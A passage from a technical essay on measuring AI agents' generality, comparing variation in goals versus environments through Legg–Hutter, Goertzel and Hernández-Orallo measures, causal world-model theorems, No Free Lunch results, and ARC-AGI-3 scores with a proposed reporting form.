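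Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is the agent's expected reward when it has that goal. The agent receives its current goal as an input along with its observations and rewards.

If the assessor weights the three maze goals equally, the agent that only reaches the exit gets a third of the maze's available credit and its rival gets two-thirds, which reverses their order under Legg and Hutter's weights. The assessor can also test retargeting by changing the goal halfway through a run without changing the maze. But the agent still receives rewards, so it may be able to ignore the stated goal and learn from the rewards instead. To rule that out, the assessor would have to withhold the rewards until the end. Someone also has to choose both sets of weights and a language for the goals, which the folded measure avoids.

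Goertzel defines a second measure, *efficient* pragmatic general intelligence, that divides what the agent achieves by the computation it uses. Suppose a planner always reaches its goal and uses 1,000 units of computation, while a program that moves at random succeeds 5% of the time and uses one unit. The planner scores 0.001 and the random program scores 0.05.

A third measure, *intellectual breadth*, describes how evenly an agent's success is spread over combinations of goals and environments. It is the entropy of each combination's share of the agent's total success, which is highest when the shares are equal. With four equally weighted goals and equal use of computation, an agent that achieves each goal 1% of the time has the maximum breadth of 2 bits, while one that always achieves three goals and achieves the fourth half the time has 1.95 bits. Goertzel presents breadth as largely independent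 of how well an agent performs, so it makes sense only alongside one of the other scores.

### Sampling games

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) leaves the goal inside the environment but makes the score practical to estimate. The tester draws games at random from a game description language such as GDL and averages the agent's results. Each game's chance of selection is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time lowers that chance as much as adding one bit to the description. A fixed opponent counts as part of the game, so chess against Deep Blue would have a long description and would rarely come up. The estimate gets more accurate with each game, and the tester can stop at any point.

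Schaul and colleagues also limit the agent's time and divide it into a learning phase and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to end the learning phase. The game then restarts, and the agent's score is its average result from then on. In the example with 100 boxes, the robot could look for the prize during the learning phase and then open the right box first every time, which would raise its score from about 0.02 to 1. The learning phase removes most of the penalty for not knowing the goal. But two agents that both find the goal before time runs out may get the same score, even if one needed a hundred attempts and the other ten thousand.

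Schaul and colleagues thought the general game playing competition favoured reasoning over learning by giving players the full rules, so agents in their test have to discover both the rules and the goal. They also rejected Goertzel's division by computation, because a "hyperactive" agent could exploit it by acting very fast and at random, like the random program above.

They defend the extra weight on simple games by arguing that a general agent ought to handle simple tasks, and they question the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes. They also argue that complex games have substantial total weight because there are so many of them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reach the opposite conclusion about Legg and Hutter's measure, estimating that about 16 of the simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight.

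Both claims depend on the reference machine or game language. The weights add up to at most 1, so the total weight of environments longer than n bits must shrink towards zero as n grows. If that total halves with each extra bit, environments of up to four bits have about 94% of the weight. On a machine where the total shrinks more slowly, complex environments count for much more.

### Choosing environments that separate agents

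Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that someone could administer in a reasonable time, so they looked for environments in which good and bad agents get different results. They impose two main conditions:

- In a *reward-sensitive* environment, the agent's choices can always still affect its total reward within some fixed number of actions.
- In a *balanced* environment, rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random averages 0.

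In one of their examples, a robot sees three cells in each round, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty. It presses the button for one of the cells. The white ball scores 1, the black ball −1 and the empty cell 0. Four arrangements of the balls are equally likely. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, because that cell holds the white ball in two arrangements and is empty in the other two. Always pressing the second or third button averages −1/4. Pressing at random averages 0, and a robot that has worked out the rule averages 1.

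Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward makes the first few actions too important. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give an earlier version of the ball task that respects this limit by halving the reward each round. Half of the available reward therefore depends on the robot's first press. Their own measure uses the average reward per action, so a few early mistakes hardly matter in a long test.

Because the goal is part of the environment, restricting environments also restricts goals. An environment that rewards a robot only once, for delivering a parcel, isn't reward-sensitive, because nothing the robot does after the delivery affects its reward. The condition therefore excludes the simplest reachability goals, unless the task repeats. Checkers isn't reward-sensitive either, because some positions are lost whatever the player does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest fixing this by scoring a late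 loss above an early one, but that slightly changes the player's goal.

Their final proposal is an *anytime* test, which adapts the complexity of the environments to the agent's level and gives a better estimate the longer it runs. It measures an environment's complexity as its program length plus the logarithm of its longest response time, so that the test doesn't stall while an environment computes its next observation.

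### The measure in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Legg and Hutter's score as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as a continuous scale from artificial general intelligence through superintelligence to AIXI, so exact thresholds aren't needed. The paper also argues that as a set of benchmarks becomes broad enough to approach the score, AIXI will eventually outperform more specialised algorithms. Leike and Hutter's results imply that this holds only if AIXI and the score use compatible reference machines.

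Two papers question the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them by simplicity. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that weighting environments at all requires assuming that they can be compared and combined into one number. Separating goals from environments doesn't avoid this assumption, because the assessor still has to decide how much reaching the exit is worth compared with fetching the key, the lamp and the rope.

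Hernández-Orallo developed a narrower test, the C-test, in the late 1990s. The agent has to find the missing letter in series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and the questions are ranked by the complexity of the pattern. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a new C-test that uses language models as a reference. Legg and Hutter mainly criticised the original because the agent's answers don't affect what it sees next. The goal is also always the same, so a C-test can compare how well agents recognise patterns but not how many kinds of goal they can pursue.

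*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum of performance scores, each between 0 and 1, over a finite list of tasks. An assessor can compute this sum directly, without a reference machine, but has to choose the tasks and weights by hand. The list could contain one maze with three stated goals, or three mazes with the same goal.

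## Choosing between wider goals and wider environments

An agent needs different knowledge to handle three goals in one maze than to handle one goal in three mazes. If the maze stays the same, an agent that knows its transition probabilities can work out the best policy for any goal. If the maze changes, those probabilities may change, and to predict the new ones the agent has to know which parts of the world affect which others.

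### The belt and the gate

Suppose a timer switches on a machine in a warehouse every morning. The machine has a conveyor belt and a gate. On 40% of mornings the belt starts and the gate opens, and on 40% neither happens. On 10% only the belt starts, and on 10% only the gate opens.

The belt's motor may open the gate. In that case, the belt starts on half of all mornings, and the gate opens 80% of the time when the belt is running and 20% of the time when it isn't. Or a switch on the gate may start the belt. The same description then applies with "belt" and "gate" swapped, and produces the same four percentages.

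A robot's goals might involve the belt, the gate, or a long sequence of both over many mornings. Its chance of achieving any of them depends only on the four percentages, so the best policy is the same whether the belt drives the gate or the gate drives the belt. A robot could therefore follow the best policy for every LTL goal in this warehouse without knowing which one drives the other.

Now a technician locks the belt. The robot has to choose its route before it can see the gate. Getting through the gate is worth 100, finding it closed is worth nothing, and taking a slow side corridor is always worth 35. If the belt opens the gate, the gate will open on only 20% of mornings, so the robot should take the corridor. If the gate starts the belt, the lock doesn't affect the gate, which still opens half the time, so going there is worth 50 on average.

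*General agents contain world models*, the source of the world-model theorem, uses an abstract version of this example with two variables, X and Y. The paper concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

But the distinction between the two depends on the world description. If the robot could lock the belt itself, locking would be one of its actions, and the transition probabilities for that action would show which part drives the other.

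### What adapting to changes requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers the other half of the comparison, an agent with one fixed objective that has to do well after many kinds of change to its environment. A change can force a variable to some value, as the lock does, or shift its value, and a tester can also choose between changes at random. The agent knows what the change is but not its effects.

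They prove that if the agent makes the best decision after every such change, a tester can reconstruct the full causal model from its decisions. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The method resembles the bets in the world-model theorem. Suppose the tester tells the robot that the technician will lock the belt with probability q and will otherwise wedge the gate open. If the belt drives the gate, going to the gate is worth 100 − 80q. This drops below 35 once q passes about 81%, and the robot switches. The tester can use this switching point to calculate that the gate opens 20% of the time when the belt is locked. If the gate drives the belt, going to the gate is worth at least 50 for every q, so the robot never switches.

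The theorem holds for almost all decision problems. It fails, for example, when a variable affects only how widely the payoff varies and not its average, because the agent's decisions then can't be used to learn about that variable.

A more serious limitation is that the 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, whereas the world-model theorem is about agents that act on it. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such agents. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended it to sequences of decisions.

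A causal model is also enough to find the best policy for any other objective in the same environment, so the decisions of the agent in the theorem contain the information a planner would need for a new goal. But the agent itself still isn't retargetable, because it has only one objective and may have no input for another. An assessor therefore needs to test goals as well as environments.

### The case for varying goals

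Someone who wants to measure search has a reason to test a wider range of goals rather than a wider range of environments. An unfamiliar environment also tests how well an agent gathers information and updates its model. Wentworth's definition of search excludes both abilities, so an agent can fail in an unfamiliar environment even if its search is excellent.

An experiment by Yamin and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. An agent walks along a corridor to a fork and must reach the upper or lower end, depending on its goal. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nothing in the agent's surroundings shows this. An agent that always makes the same move at the fork for a given goal can succeed at most half the time.

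A network without memory succeeded in 19% of tests. It often hesitated at the fork, because training rewarded opposite moves there in different episodes. The same kind of network succeeded every time when the researchers gave it information about whether the controls were swapped. A network without this information but with a memory of its last few steps reached 88%, because it could try one direction, see where it went and turn back if necessary. The maze contains only one real decision, so there is little to search, and the difference between 19% and 100% comes from information about how the controls work.

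If the agent has learned its own model, changing only the goal doesn't isolate search either. *AnyGoal* (2026) is a benchmark that keeps the physical rules of an environment and changes the task. In one example, a learned world model fails when the new task is to avoid a block, even though this takes only familiar movements. The training data for such models often come from agents pursuing a particular goal, so they may contain little information about actions that only a different goal would require.

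To measure search alone, a tester should therefore give the planner a correct world description along with each goal, so that a low score can't result from a poor model of the world.

### The case for varying environments

A planner can accept every LTL goal and still work in only one warehouse, perhaps because its programmer wrote the floor plan into the code. If the owner moves a shelf, the planner may send robots into it. A measure of generality that varies only the goal would still rank this planner near the top.

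The problem is worse if johnswentworth is right that heuristics depend on the environment but hardly on the goal. In that case, changing the goal barely tests a planner's heuristics, which may be its most specialised part. A fair test of search would also change the world description while keeping the goal fixed, to see whether the planner can use the new description without its programmer's help.

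This test still doesn't require the planner to learn anything. General game playing is similar, since a player receives new rules and new payoffs together. Varying environments therefore makes sense even for a pure search process, as long as the tester describes them. Withholding the description makes sense when the system will have to work somewhere nobody has described, such as a house it has never entered.

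### Why equal weights don't work

An assessor might hope to avoid choosing goals and environments by averaging over all of them equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show why this fails for *black-box* search, in which a program can test candidates but can't see how the scoring works. An *objective function* f gives every candidate a score. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

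Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all objective functions, m is the number of different candidates tested, and d is the list of scores found. Every method therefore has the same average performance, including random search.

Suppose each of three rooms either contains a parcel or doesn't, which gives eight arrangements. A robot may look in two rooms. Whichever two it chooses, it finds at least one parcel in six of the eight arrangements. Choosing the second room based on what it saw in the first doesn't help, because when all arrangements count equally, the contents of one room give no information about the others.

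If parcels usually arrive in room 3, on the other hand, the robot should look there first. In general, a method's average score is

Σ P(f) × (the method's score on f)

where P(f) is the probability of facing objective f. A method does well if it suits the objectives that are likely to come up. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that equal probabilities are a tool for proving results and not a recommendation. He adds that showing the real world's probabilities are unequal isn't enough to justify a favourite method, because the method still has to suit those particular probabilities.

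Exact ties between search methods are rare when the assessor picks a smaller set of objectives. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all methods tie on a set of equally likely objectives only if shuffling the candidates' scores always produces an objective in the set. The set in which exactly one room has a parcel passes this test, but the set in which only room 3 has one doesn't. With three rooms, 15 of the 255 possible sets pass, and with ten, 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ do.

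The theorem doesn't cover planners that can read their goals. Equal weights are also a poor choice for these planners, but the reason is different. Most of the weighted goals are arbitrary sets of states that nobody would ask for, which is why the program that always returned "right" could score about half as well as a perfect planner in the delivery world.

Weighting all environments equally also fails when an agent has to learn about them. Wolpert describes a related theorem for learning, in which one scientist uses whichever prediction method did best on held-out data and another uses whichever did worst. The two predict unseen cases equally well on average if every possible pattern in the world gets equal weight. An assessor who wants to reward learning has to give more weight to worlds where past experience is a useful guide.

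### One average for both

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, combines the two criteria in a single objective, which is for a generalist agent to maximise its expected reward averaged over environments and tasks together. The agent receives the task but may have to work out how the environment behaves.

This average can hide the difference an assessor cares about. Suppose ten goals and ten warehouses make 100 combinations. One planner achieves all ten goals in a single warehouse, and another achieves a single goal in all ten. With equal weights, both score 10%. A company with one warehouse and varied orders should buy the planner that handles ten goals, while a company that wants the same job done at ten sites should buy the other. The full grid of results would show each company which to choose.

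Counting environments has the same weakness as counting goals, since a hundred warehouses might differ only in the colour of their walls. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) offers a practical check for the games in its benchmark. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, if the separate programs have 400 lines each, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer would suggest that the games are too similar.

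### Placing real systems on both scales

A route planner works with any road map but accepts only one kind of goal, a destination. LAMA, the reachability planner from the translation experiments, accepts a wider range of goals and works in a wider range of environments. Its goals are formulas about the final state, and it works in any world that a user can describe in PDDL with one outcome per action, including road maps. However, it relies on the user to model that world.

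DeepLTL accepts a much richer goal language than LAMA, but each trained agent works in only one kind of environment, so neither system is more general overall.

DeepMind's XLand project widened goals and environments together. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a program that generated three-dimensional worlds and games, in which each agent received its goal as an input. Goals combined simple relations, such as being near a yellow sphere or holding a purple cube, using "and", "or" and "not". The final agents had trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The goals were still narrow, because they described the present state and the agent earned reward for as long as they held. All the worlds also shared the same physics and small set of objects. AdA, a 2023 successor, added hidden rules about what happens when objects touch, which the agent had to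 discover within a few attempts.

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, takes instructions in ordinary language and acts in several commercial video games. Its developers also tested it in games it hadn't trained on and in worlds generated by another model. SIMA 2's range of goals and environments is wider than XLand's, but someone still has to decide what counts as success.

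| System | Goals it receives | Environments | Source of the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | One destination | Any road map | The user |
| LAMA | Formulas about the last state | Any suitable world written in PDDL | The user |
| DeepLTL | LTL formulas | One kind of world per trained agent | Training |
| XLand agents (2021) | Combinations of simple relations | Generated worlds with shared physics | Training and observation |
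| SIMA 2 (2025) | Ordinary sentences | Several video games and generated worlds | Training and observation |

### Benchmarks with no stated goal

An agent can also cope with a wide range of environments without receiving any goals. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of controls. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has at least six levels that build on one another. The designers checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the introductory one.

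The benchmark tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and combines them in one score that compares the agent's number of actions with a human's. The score doesn't count reasoning between actions. An agent that plans poorly can therefore get the same low score as one that misunderstands how to win.

Scores on the benchmark rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026) put frontier AI's score at 0.26% in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

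These scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, it reached 99.9%. OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The scores therefore measure the model and its harness together, as with LAMA and its translators.

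The results are strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can learn and plan in unfamiliar games. They don't show how many kinds of goal it can pursue there, because each level has one fixed goal. A small extension would measure this. After an agent finishes a game, the tester could give it a new goal under the same rules, such as reaching the exit without touching any red cell. By then the agent should have a good model of the game, so a failure would more likely come from its search or from misreading the goal.

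### A form for reporting generality

An assessor can avoid forcing goals and environments into one number by reporting five things:

- **Goal language.** List the kinds of goal statement the system accepts and the rule for success. Include any translator that is part of the system.
- **Range of environments.** Explain how the tester chose the environments, how much they differ, and whether the system received a description of each one.
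- **Failure rate.** Name the goals tested and their weights. Give the average shortfall as well as the largest, because one impossible-looking goal can push the largest to 1.
- **Depth.** Give the greatest number of subgoals in a row that the tester tried, and the depth at which the system began to fail.
- **Compute.** Give the cost of training and of each plan, along with any time limit and the harness.

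The compute entry needs to list the actual settings, because more reasoning doesn't always cost more. With the standard harness, ARC Prize spent $48,090 running GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, and the model scored 38.6%. At maximum effort, ARC Prize spent $26,098 and the model scored 62.7%, because it finished games in fewer actions.

Here is the form filled in for three systems. The lookup table is the one from the first section, which stores a correct plan for every achievable reachability goal in the delivery world. The DeepLTL column covers only the DeepLTL test with overlapping coloured regions.

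| Entry | Lookup table | DeepLTL | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal language | Every reachability goal | LTL formulas | No stated goals |
| Range of environments | One world with 20 states | One kind of flat world | 55 semi-private games, with no description |
| Failure rate | 0 | At most 0.14 on five formulas | Not measured, but a score of 99.9% against human action counts |
| Depth | 1 subgoal | About 5 places to visit | At least 6 levels per game |
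| Compute | About 21 million stored plans | 15 million training steps | $18,817, with reasoning preserved between requests |

The figure of 55 games comes from Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, which also lists 25 public games and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize doesn't treat scores on the public games as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to them. For the same reason, a tester should keep some forms of goal statement secret until the test, as well as some of the worlds.
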